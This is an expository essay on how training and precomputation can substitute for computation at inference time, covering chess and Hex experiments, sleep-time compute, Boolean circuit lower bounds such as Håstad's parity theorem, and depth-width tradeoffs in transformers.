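The curve ends at a search of one node, where the network plays without looking ahead. Suppose training takes A units of compute and each move takes B. Training ten times as much adds 9A and saves 14/15 of B on each move, so the savings match the extra training compute after about 9.6 × A/B moves. If A is a million times B, that is nearly ten million moves.

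Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. He attributed the difference to search having to optimize only for the current position, while training has to cover the whole range of positions. His curve relates training compute to compute during play, but does not hold storage fixed, because he varied the size of the network as well as the length of training. It also comes from one small game, and he left open whether other games would behave the same way.

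### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to play chess without searching during play. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The transformers were trained to predict each evaluation as one of 128 ranges of winning probability. The largest had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. To choose a move, it evaluates every legal move, usually about 30, and picks the one with the best predicted value.

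Against people on Lichess, the network reached a blitz Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but it reached only 2299 against other programs. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's methods. Ruoss and colleagues obtained the following results in a tournament among programs and on 10,000 puzzles that required a full sequence of correct moves.

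| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

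Training replaced much of the search, but Stockfish still led by about 400 points. Search also added more than 400 points to each of the other two networks.

Some of the failures occurred because the network's input contains only the current position. It cannot detect that a position has occurred before, so it may stumble into a draw by repetition. In winning positions, several moves often fell into the top range of winning probability, and the network switched between plans without finishing the game. For such cases, Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that if the network gave each of its top five moves a winning probability above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. The Lichess ratings therefore involved some search. A chess master who reviewed the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more severely than people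 do.

The network reduces the number of sequential steps but not the total computation. A forward pass through 270 million parameters for an input of 79 tokens takes about 40 billion arithmetic operations, so evaluating 30 moves takes more than a trillion, which is probably more than Stockfish needs for its search. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractical in terms of speed. The sequential steps are few because each evaluation passes through only 16 layers and all 30 evaluations can run at the same time.

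### New rules or stored results

One objection to calling this precomputation is that the network may have compressed the search into new rules instead of storing its results. Ruoss and colleagues take a similar view and argue that memorization cannot explain the network's play. Only 14.7% of the positions in their main test set and 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appeared in the training data, so a list of the training positions would have had no entry for the rest.

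The network is also too small to store the evaluations as a literal list. Recording which of 128 ranges an evaluation falls in takes 7 bits, so the 15.3 billion evaluations would take about 107 billion bits, even without the positions they belong to. The network's 270 million parameters, at 32 bits each, hold fewer than 9 billion bits. It might still store a compressed list, because similar positions often have similar evaluations, and a network could exploit that without doing anything like a search.

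Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller networks that all had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 40.5% with 4 layers, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16. This is some evidence of computation, because looking up a stored answer should not require so many steps in sequence. But accuracy did not always rise with depth. The 2-layer network solved 54.7% of the puzzles, more than the 4-layer network, and the 32-layer network did no better than the 8-layer one.

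Some networks also handle positions that are difficult for search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, gives the example of a fortress, where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Searching deeper often fails to reveal a fortress, because nothing changes. The team's network found the only drawing move and correctly judged the position a draw, which suggests that it used a rule about the position's structure. However, this is weak evidence because it is a single well-chosen example and comes from a different network.

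As the objection says, the network probably did not store Stockfish's evaluations one by one. This is still precomputation, because during play the network uses work that Stockfish and the training program did in advance. A rainbow table does not store individual answers either. If good evaluations of chess positions are deep in Bennett's sense, the slow-growth law also implies that no quick training process could have produced them from scratch. Most of the depth would then come from the 24 years of Stockfish's computing time.

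The objection matters more for how much storage a network needs. If training finds a better rule, the network can save time without using more space, as the Leonardo program did when it kept only the last two numbers. The chess results suggest that both more space and a better method can help. Ruoss and colleagues' networks improved with size, from a tournament rating of 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2299 at 270 million. But Ruoss and colleagues also report that the Leela team's transformers played better at a similar size and with less computation, because their design suits chess. Neither finding shows what happens inside the layers. They might carry out a shortened search or combine many patterns, and researchers would have to examine the network's internal computations to tell which.

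### Computing before the question arrives

Since Jones's experiment, developers have also had language models do more computation after a question arrives. The resulting long chains of reasoning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell et al., 2025) describes a method for doing part of this work before the question arrives. A model often already has the relevant material, such as a document or a company's code, while it waits for a question. In this method, the model uses this time to write out inferences that might be useful later, then answers from these notes.

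For example, a document might list a shop's stock and prices. These are recorded facts, and a model could not recover them by reasoning if someone deleted the document. The total value of the stock is a recomputable result, which the model can either work out in advance and store in the notes or compute when someone asks.

Lin and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems by separating each problem's background from its question. Models that had already written notes on the background needed about a fifth as many tokens at question time to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on grade-school problems and up to 18% on competition problems. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. Lin and colleagues counted a token written at question time as ten times as expensive as one written earlier, because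 fast responses cost more to provide. The saving would be smaller if all tokens cost the same.

The notes did not always help. OpenAI's o1 gained little on the competition problems. On the grade-school problems, models with a large compute budget at question time did slightly better without notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. Writing ten sets of notes generally gave worse results than writing five.

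Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background, since a model writing notes has to guess which results someone will want. The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the factor of five may not hold for them. The savings in *Sleep-time Compute* are also not directly comparable to Jones's rate for Hex, because Jones traded training against search, while Lin and colleagues left the parameters unchanged and stored the precomputed results as text. Neither result gives a general rate at which training can replace computation at question time.

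## How circuit size depends on depth

The Hex and chess experiments measure tradeoffs for particular games and networks. For Boolean circuits, which are simpler than neural networks, mathematicians can prove how much larger a circuit must be when it has fewer steps.

A Boolean circuit computes a function of n bits by passing them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A gate's output can feed any number of later gates, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* leaves NOT gates out of both counts, because moving them all to the inputs at most doubles the size.

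As in a neural network, depth corresponds to online time if each level runs in parallel, and size corresponds roughly to stored space. In a circuit of two-input gates with depth d, each output can depend on at most 2^d input bits, so with a fixed number of levels it can't depend on all of a long input. Theorems about shallow circuits therefore usually allow AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.

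### The table as a two-level circuit

Every function has a circuit with only two levels, which is in effect its lookup table. For example, the function that is 1 when at least two of three bits are 1 has a table with eight rows, and the output is 1 in four of them: 011, 101, 110 and 111. The circuit has one AND gate, called a term, for each of these four rows. The gate for 011 takes the negation of the first bit along with the second and third bits, so it outputs 1 only for that row. The AND gates compare the input with all four rows at once, and an OR gate combines their results.

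Some two-level circuits are smaller than this. Three terms are enough here, one for each pair of bits, because any two bits that are both 1 determine the output. Each term leaves out one bit and so covers two rows.

### Most functions need large circuits

The circuits for most functions can't be much smaller than their tables. Claude Shannon proved this in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) by counting circuits. Xu (2021), in *Separating Circuits*, gives a modern version of the proof for gates with two inputs. Such a gate has a table with four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types. In a circuit with S gates and n input bits, each gate takes its two inputs from at most n + S wires. Since the order in which someone numbers the gates makes no difference, the number of functions that such circuits can compute is at most

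(16 × (n + S)²)^S / S!

For n = 16 and S = 3,500, this comes to about 2^60,300. There are 2^65,536 functions on 16 bits, so fewer than one in 2^5,000 has a circuit of at most 3,500 gates. As n grows, the number of gates that almost all functions need approaches 2ⁿ/n, which is 4,096 for n = 16.

In 1958 Oleg Lupanov matched this bound with a construction that works for every function. In Xu's account, the circuit for a 16-bit function treats the table as a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns. The first eight input bits select the row and the last eight select the column. The designer cuts the grid into 64 strips of four rows each. Within a strip, each column contains four bits, so the 256 columns have at most 16 different patterns. The circuit handles each pattern once, however many columns share it. One part checks whether the input's column has the pattern, another checks whether the pattern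 has a 1 in the input's row, and an AND gate combines the two. The whole circuit takes about 23,000 gates. For larger n the strips become taller, and the total approaches 2ⁿ/n, which is Shannon's lower bound.

*On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) interprets the bound in terms of compression. Describing a circuit of 2ⁿ/n gates takes about n bits per gate, or about 2ⁿ bits in total, the size of the table. So a typical function's smallest circuit, like its shortest program, takes about as much space as its table. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) points out that Shannon's argument extends to circuits that make some mistakes. For any fixed advantage over guessing, most functions still need a number of gates proportional to 2ⁿ/n.

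Functions with much smaller circuits are therefore rare, and a small circuit shows that a function has structure. Engineers rely on such functions. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* attributes the modest size of real processors to designers building large circuits from small modules. Suppose a function of 16 bits is the AND of two functions of eight bits each. By Shannon's estimate, each part needs about 32 gates, so the whole needs about 65 instead of 4,096, but most functions can't be split this way.

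A function can have a short description but no small circuit. For example, a short program could go through all the functions on 16 bits in a fixed order and print the table of the first one that no circuit of 3,500 gates computes. That table is a recomputable result, although the program would take an impractically long time to run.

It is also very hard to prove that a particular function has no small circuit. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and theorists expect many of them to need enormous circuits. Yet Xu reports that the best lower bound for a specific problem in NP is about 3.1n two-input gates, where n is the number of input bits. For a 1,000-bit input, that is about 3,100 gates, while a typical function needs more than 10²⁹⁷. So failing to find a small circuit is weak evidence that a function is table-like.

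### Parity on 16 bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For 16 bits, the truth table has 65,536 rows. Half of them have the output 1, so the two-level circuit that copies the table has 32,768 terms.

No two-level circuit of this form can do better. A term that ignored one of the bits would give the same result for two inputs that differ only in that bit, but those inputs have opposite parities. Every term must therefore check all 16 bits, so it covers only one row. The function that copies the first bit also outputs 1 in 32,768 rows, but it needs no gates.

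More levels make the circuit much smaller. A circuit can divide the 16 bits into four blocks of four and compute the parity of each block. Each block takes eight terms, half the 16 rows of its truth table, so the four blocks take 32. The parity of the whole string is the parity of these four results, which takes another eight terms, for a total of 40. This circuit has four levels, alternating between AND and OR.

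The smallest version uses exclusive-or (XOR) gates, each of which gives the parity of two bits. Eight gates reduce the 16 bits to eight, four more reduce those to four, two more reduce those to two, and a final gate gives the parity of all 16. The circuit has 15 gates in four levels.

| Method | 16 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 65,536 rows | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows |
| Two-level circuit | 32,768 terms | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ terms |
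| Two stages of equal blocks | 40 terms in 4 levels | 1,152 terms in 4 levels |
| Tree of XOR gates | 15 gates in 4 levels | 63 gates in 6 levels |

On 16 bits, the XOR tree looks as shallow as the two-stage circuit only because its gates are more powerful. Building each XOR from two-input AND and OR gates takes three gates in two levels, so the tree becomes 45 gates in eight levels. The two-stage circuit also has 45 gates, 40 ANDs and five ORs, but it has 200 input wires compared with the tree's 90.

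A designer can remove a level from the block circuit by writing the parity of each block as an AND of ORs instead of an OR of ANDs. This puts two levels of AND gates next to each other, and they merge into one. The resulting three-level circuit needs 73 gates, because it has to compute both the parity of each block and its opposite. On 16 bits, going from two levels to three reduces the circuit from more than 32,000 gates to 73, and adding a fourth reduces it only to 45.

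### Håstad's theorem

In general, a circuit with d levels can compute the parity of n bits using about n × 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that this is close to the best possible. For each fixed d, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with d levels needs at least

2^(c × n^(1/(d−1)))

gates once n is large enough, where c is a positive constant. With a million input bits, and ignoring c, the exponent is a million for two levels, 1,000 for three, 100 for four and 10 for seven. Each level helps a great deal, but for any fixed number of levels the size still grows faster than every power of n.

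The proof fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 1 decides an OR gate and a single 0 decides an AND gate, so random values simplify most of the circuit. They do not simplify parity, because whatever values the fixed bits have, the circuit must still compute the parity of the remaining bits or its negation.

Suppose part of the circuit is an AND of ORs with at most k inputs each, and each bit stays free with probability p. By Håstad's main lemma, the chance that the result cannot be rewritten as an OR of ANDs with fewer than s inputs each is less than (5pk)^s, for small p. This bound is 2^(−s) when k = s and p = 1/(10s). If 2^s is larger than the number of gates, some choice of random values makes the rewriting succeed everywhere at once. The circuit then has two adjacent levels of OR gates, which merge, so it loses a level.

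Each round leaves about 1/(10s) of the bits free. Once the circuit is down to two levels, roughly n/s^(d−2) bits remain, ignoring constants, and no term contains more than s of them. But every term in a two-level parity circuit must contain every remaining bit. So the circuit can exist only if s^(d−1) is at least about n, which gives the n^(1/(d−1)) in the exponent.

Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, checked a version of the theorem by computer, with the help of AI coding agents. The theorem is a poor guide to circuit size for inputs of moderate length. With the constants in Wesonga's version, the formula guarantees only that a three-level circuit needs at least one gate until the input reaches about 33 million bits. Wesonga did not try to optimize the constants, but even Håstad's original theorem describes how circuit size grows with input length rather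 than the exact size for 16 or 1,000 bits.

The bound now has a second proof. Håstad's proof starts at the inputs and removes levels from the bottom. Korten (2026), in *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths*, starts at the output and follows a path down through the circuit, choosing at each gate a set of inputs that are still hard for the circuit to distinguish. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human help, found the first top-down proof for arbitrary depth, but with a weaker bound. Korten then improved the bound and, with further help from the model, reached Håstad's exponent.

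Small circuits of fixed depth can't approximate parity well either. Håstad (2012), in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, showed that a circuit with d levels and S gates has a correlation with the parity of n bits of at most 2^(−c × n/(log S)^(d−1)), for some positive constant c that may depend on d. A correlation of zero means that the circuit is right half the time, as often as a coin toss, and a small circuit of fixed depth does barely better on long inputs.

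Håstad's 1986 paper also shows that extra levels matter for functions other than parity. For every depth d, it gives functions that have circuits of linear size with d levels but need exponential size with d − 1. Removing a single level can therefore greatly increase the size needed, even when many levels remain.

### Threshold gates

A threshold gate multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed value. A majority gate is a threshold gate that outputs 1 when at least half its inputs are 1. A circuit of threshold gates can compute parity with only two levels and few gates.

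For 16 bits, the first level has 16 gates, and gate k outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1. The output gate adds the results of the odd-numbered gates, subtracts those of the even-numbered gates, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. If five of the bits are 1, the first five gates output 1, and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If six are 1, the total is 0. The circuit has 17 gates, and the same design needs n + 1 gates for n bits.

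This wide, shallow circuit counts the 1s instead of storing a table. It needs one gate for each possible count, while the two-level circuit of AND and OR gates needs one for each table row with an odd number of 1s. Whether a limit on depth forces a table-like solution therefore depends on what each gate can do. A threshold gate closely resembles an artificial neuron, and researchers often model transformers as threshold circuits.

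Threshold circuits for parity still use more wires than the XOR tree, since each of the first n gates reads all n bits. Some of these extra wires are unavoidable. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) cites a theorem by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks that threshold circuits of depth d need at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute parity, for a constant c. The term c^(−d) shrinks rapidly as depth grows, so the bound quickly approaches n.

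Small constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot simulate threshold gates. If they could, replacing each threshold gate in the circuit above with one would give a small constant-depth circuit for parity, which Håstad's theorem rules out. Håstad also proved a similar exponential lower bound for majority directly.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists group problems by the circuits that solve them. A circuit family contains one circuit for each input length n. It has polynomial size if the number of gates stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³. Three classes of polynomial-size circuits matter most here.

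| Class | Gates | Depth | Contains parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | Constant | No |
| TC0 | Threshold gates with any number of inputs | Constant | Yes |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | Proportional to log n | Yes |

Everything in AC0 is also in TC0, because AND and OR are special cases of threshold gates. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, because two-input gates can add n bits in depth proportional to log n. Parity is in TC0 but not in AC0, so TC0 and NC1 are both strictly larger than AC0.

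Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger than TC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this separation as widely believed and gives examples of problems that might establish it. One is a type of composition problem, which includes tracking five cards through a long series of shuffles. A circuit of logarithmic depth can combine the shuffles in pairs, as the XOR tree combines bits, but no one knows how to combine them with threshold gates in constant depth and polynomial size.

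The proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity needs no conjecture, but the known lower bounds for larger circuit classes are very weak. Korten's list of distant goals for the field still includes a proof that NC1 differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) notes that theorists cannot even rule out NC1 circuits for all of NEXP, a class whose problems can have exponentially long solutions. Claims that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve some problem in NC1 usually rest on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

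### Uniform circuits and advice

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a separate circuit for each length. A family of circuits is uniform if one finite program can produce all of them. The XOR trees for parity are uniform because the same few instructions, pairing up the bits and then pairing up the results, produce the tree for any length. Uniformity is a natural candidate for what makes something an algorithm.

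A non-uniform family may have an unrelated circuit for each input length, with no program that produces them all. Even trivial circuits can therefore compute something that no computer program can. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, the nth circuit can ignore its input and always output 1 if the nth program eventually stops, and always output 0 otherwise. Each circuit only outputs a constant, but no program can determine the right constant for every circuit, because that would solve the halting problem. For the same reason, Beame and Sabharwal (2004) observe in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* that polynomial-size circuits can solve some undecidable problems.

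Richard Karp and Richard Lipton described non-uniformity in terms of "advice", an extra string that an ordinary program receives along with its input and that depends only on the input's length. Polynomial-time programs with polynomial-length advice can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits can. Advice is a form of precomputation measured only by the length of its result, not by the work needed to produce it.

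Advice is much weaker than a full lookup table, because every input of the same length gets the same string. With n² bits of advice, a program for 64-bit inputs gets 4,096 bits to use for all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs.

Even this much precomputation probably wouldn't make the hardest problems in NP easy. Karp and Lipton showed that if polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, a large hierarchy of apparently harder problems would collapse to its second level, which most theorists doubt. Their argument uses the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A circuit that decides whether a solution exists can also be used to find one, by setting the variables one at a time and checking at each step that a solution is still possible. Because the finished solution is easy to check, one could guess such a circuit and verify its results, which would reduce every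 higher level of the hierarchy to the second.

Håstad's theorem also applies to non-uniform circuits. Wesonga's formal version places no restriction on how the circuit for each input length is produced. Even if the designer spends unlimited time on each length and uses any method of search or training, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of levels cannot compute parity at every length.

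## Trading depth for width in transformers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of sequential steps on every prompt. Each layer also takes a fixed number of steps: attention computes weighted averages over the tokens, then a small network processes each token's list of numbers. A longer prompt gives every layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add any layers.

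### The TC0 bound

One forward pass is therefore similar to a threshold circuit of constant depth. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a uniform family of threshold circuits with constant depth and polynomial size can simulate a transformer's forward pass, so any problem the transformer solves in one pass is in TC0. The proof assumes that, for a prompt of n tokens, every number in the computation has on the order of log n bits, and that a program could evaluate the small networks inside each layer using about that much memory.

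An 11-bit number can point to any of the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read, but it can't hold the whole prompt, so the network has to spread its work over many tokens. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program allowed numbers with unlimited digits. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) proves the bound even for precision far beyond what is practical. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a proof that constant precision lowers the bound to AC0, which does not contain parity. Real models use a constant 16 or 32 bits, but 32 bits are enough to count the 1s in any prompt of ordinary length.

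Proofs that a particular problem is too hard for one pass usually also depend on a conjecture. For example, a transformer cannot solve systems of linear equations in one pass if TC0 differs from P. The bound applies only to exact solutions for inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer may still solve short instances. It also does not apply when a model takes its own output as input, as it does when it writes out intermediate steps.

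### One hundred shuffles

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a shallow transformer can carry out a process with many steps. They studied automata, which have a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and an input symbol. A shortcut solution is a network that reproduces an automaton's computation with far fewer layers than the computation has steps.

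Suppose a dealer has a pile of five cards, including the ace of spades, and makes 100 moves. Each move is either A, which swaps the top two cards, or B, which puts the top card on the bottom. The state is the ace's position, from 1 at the top to 5 at the bottom. The network receives the ace's starting position and the sequence of 100 symbols, and has to find the ace's final position.

The most direct solution uses one layer per shuffle, or 100 layers in total. Each layer holds the same rule, with ten entries for the ten combinations of position and symbol, and passes the new position to the next layer.

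At the other extreme, a network of constant depth can use a lookup table to compare the input with every possible sequence at once. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, so the table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries for each starting position.

A network can also divide the work into blocks. With ten layers, each layer handles ten shuffles by looking up one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of symbols. Halving the number of layers squares the number of strings per layer, so with five layers, each would need about a million. With two layers, each would need about 10¹⁵ strings.

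Liu and colleagues describe a better method, which combines the shuffles in pairs without first locating the ace. Each shuffle has a state map, a list of where it sends the card in each of the five positions. The map for A is (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), because A swaps only the top two cards. The map for B is (5, 1, 2, 3, 4). To combine A with a following B, the network traces each position through both maps. Position 1 goes to 2 and then back to 1, position 2 goes to 1 and then to 5, and so on, giving (1, 5, 2, 3, 4). B followed by A gives (5, 2, 1, 3, 4). Combining these two results in that order gives (5, 4, 2, 1, 3), the map for the whole sequence A, B, B, A.

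The first layer turns 100 maps into 50, and later layers reduce these to 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Seven layers are therefore enough. The last map gives the ace's final position for each starting position.

| Method | Layers | What each layer stores |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle per layer | 100 | The effects of 2 symbols |
| Ten shuffles per layer | 10 | The effects of 1,024 strings |
| Complete table | A constant number | The effects of 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings |
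| Maps combined in pairs | About 7 | A rule for combining two maps |

Liu and colleagues require the network to report the state after every step, and this also takes about seven layers. In the first layer, each token combines its map with that of the token one place back. In the following layers, the distance is 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 places. This takes 573 combinations, each tracing five positions, while the sequential method takes 100 simple updates. The shortcut therefore needs fewer sequential steps but does more work in total.

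The method is a parallel algorithm rather than a lookup table, because no part of it lists sequences of shuffles. Going from 100 shuffles to 200 adds one layer but squares the number of entries in the complete table. The method works because any sequence of shuffles, however long, is equivalent to one of the 120 rearrangements of five cards, and two rearrangements in a row can be combined into one. Liu and colleagues counted a shortcut as interesting only if its width grew at most polynomially with the number of steps, which excludes the table and the blocks. In their general construction for T steps and Q states, the depth grows with log T and the width with at most Q², so the width doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

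Their construction does have to change with the length in other ways. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some of the construction's weights must grow slightly faster than the maximum input length, so that attention can pick out a single token. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) notes that the construction needs different weights for each length and leaves out some standard parts of a transformer. That paper gives a uniform version, in which one set of weights handles any length if the network repeats a block of eight layers more often for longer inputs. Without repetition, n symbols take 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. For 100 shuffles that is 33 layers instead of seven, because each round of combining takes several transformer layers.

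### Processes that need only constant depth

Some processes have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with sequence length. In Liu and colleagues' construction, a single layer computes parity by counting the 1s, much like the threshold circuit with one gate for each count. Attention finds the count by averaging the input bits, and the small network stores which counts are odd. For 100 bits, this table has 101 entries, instead of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ needed to list every sequence.

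Liu and colleagues extended this to many other automata using a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. The theorem shows that an automaton can be broken down into simple components, much as a number can be factored into primes. Solvable automata have only two types of component: counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps, like a clock, and memory cells that the input can overwrite. A transformer can handle each component with one layer and pass the results to the next. The automaton that tracks the order of four cards is solvable, so a transformer can track them in constant depth for any number of shuffles.

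The number of states can still make these networks enormous. Part of the width bound grows as Q^(2^Q), where Q is the number of states. For four states, that is about 4 billion, even ignoring constants. The theorem also guarantees only that a decomposition exists, so finding one still requires a search. Particular processes can have much smaller solutions. An elevator that moves up or down one floor at a time, and stays put when it can't go further, can be simulated with two layers for any number of floors. Attention finds the last time the elevator was at the top or bottom, and the network adds up the moves since then.

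The 120 rearrangements of five cards, however, don't break down into counters. David Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking a sequence of such rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1. A transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision could therefore track sequences of every length only if TC0 and NC1 were the same class, which most theorists doubt. Constant depth is still possible with exponential width, as in the complete table.

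Merrill and Sabharwal measured this difference in trained networks. The inputs were sequences of rearrangements of five items, and the network had to give their combined effect at every point. They used the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which are not solvable either. After training on 100 million sequences, they recorded the longest sequence on which each network was at least 95% accurate. In one series, the width was 512 and the depth ranged from 6 to 24 layers. In the other, the depth was six layers and the width ranged from 128 to 1,024. The results closely fit two formulas:

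number of layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8,

length = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7.

According to the first formula, a 24-layer network can follow about 313 rearrangements, and adding about five layers doubles that number. According to the second, doubling the width of a six-layer network adds only about seven rearrangements, so reaching 313 would require a width of about 7 × 10¹⁴ if the formula held that far. This extrapolates a very long way from only four widths, and both formulas describe the best of several training runs. But the results agree with the theory, since Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the prompt's length.

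Existing models have enough layers for inputs of moderate length. With Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 32 layers can follow any automaton for 64 symbols, and 80 layers can do so for more than 260,000. A similar method of theirs decides whether a path connects two points in a graph of n points. It finds all connections of up to one step, then two, four, eight and so on, using two layers for each doubling, so 32 layers can handle 128 points. However, the method adds n³ blank tokens to the prompt as scratch space, about two million for 128 points, so on large graphs a model would run out of width long before it ran out of depth.

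### Lower bounds on depth

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which each step appears to depend on the one before. The task is to start at the last letter of a text, find the previous place where that letter occurred, and move to the letter after it, repeating this hop k times. In the text baebcabebdea, the last letter is a, and the previous a comes just before a b. The b before that one comes just before a c, so the answer for two hops is c.

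A transformer of constant width can follow k hops in log₂ k + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down. Once every letter has a pointer to its next stop, each layer can replace every pointer with the one it leads to, which doubles the length of each jump. The networks that Sanford and colleagues trained had the same limits. On texts of 100 letters, networks with four layers could follow up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16.

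They also showed that the depth probably has to grow this way. Their proof covers cases where k grows as a power of the text length, up to the square root of that length, and where the width multiplied by the number of attention heads stays well below k. It relies on the conjecture that computers working in parallel, each with too little memory to hold the whole input, need about log n rounds of messages to distinguish a ring of n points from two rings of n/2 points.

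The restriction on width matters, because *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) shows that two layers can distinguish the rings if the width grows in proportion to n. Attention collects all n connections in a single token's list, and that token's small network computes the answer. The extra width is working space for a copy of the input, not a table of answers. But the result assumes that the small network can compute any function, so the count of two layers leaves out any sequential steps that network needs. In the paper's experiments, wide, shallow models were as accurate as deep ones on some graph tasks and ran much faster.

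They also proved, without relying on a conjecture, a limit for deciding whether a directed graph contains two points with arrows in both directions between them. If each token lists the arrows from one point, the product of width, precision, attention heads and layers must be at least proportional to n. Under this bound, halving the depth of the smallest possible transformer would require at most doubling its width. The width needed to make up for lost depth therefore differs greatly from one task to another.

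Until recently, the only such unconditional limits on function composition were for transformers with a single layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved that one layer cannot reliably apply two functions in succession if they have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first unconditional limit for any fixed number of layers. In its task, the prompt contains L functions written out as tables, and the network must look up a value in one table, use it to choose an entry in the next, and so on. The table it needs last comes first in the prompt. In the type of transformer behind current language models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so a table's tokens have no information about which entry the network will need. The tokens at the end of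 the prompt therefore have to retrieve the entries one after another.

A transformer with L + 1 layers can do this with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. With L layers, the product of the number of heads, the dimension per head and the precision must exceed n raised to the power 1/2^(4L), which is polynomial in n for any fixed L.

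This theorem barely constrains the size of real models. For two layers, the power is 1/256, so with a million tokens the product must exceed only about 1.06, which is true of every transformer. The limit also depends on information flowing one way. If tokens can receive information from both directions, about log L layers are enough, because the tables can combine in pairs. Chen and colleagues show that proving a similar limit for those transformers would require a breakthrough on threshold circuits.

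Newer results give stronger limits for other kinds of network. A state-space model reads a text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies a communication model in which an L-round method composes K functions on N values. If K is at least L + 3 and K − L is odd, the messages need at least about N/((L + 1) × K²) bits. For four rounds, seven functions and a million values, that is about 4,000 bits, ignoring constants. *Indexing* (2026) proves limits for state-space models and some related networks even when their numbers have unlimited precision, but reports that the question is still open for ordinary multi-layer transformers.

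### Storing a fact twice

In the shuffling example, the rule for each step was short enough to repeat in every layer. Repetition takes much more storage when a step requires looking up one of many stored facts. To give the birth year of Barack Obama's wife, a network first has to find that she is Michelle Obama and then look up that she was born in 1964. In a single pass, the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first. If only an early layer stores Michelle's birth year, that layer has already run by the time the network identifies her.

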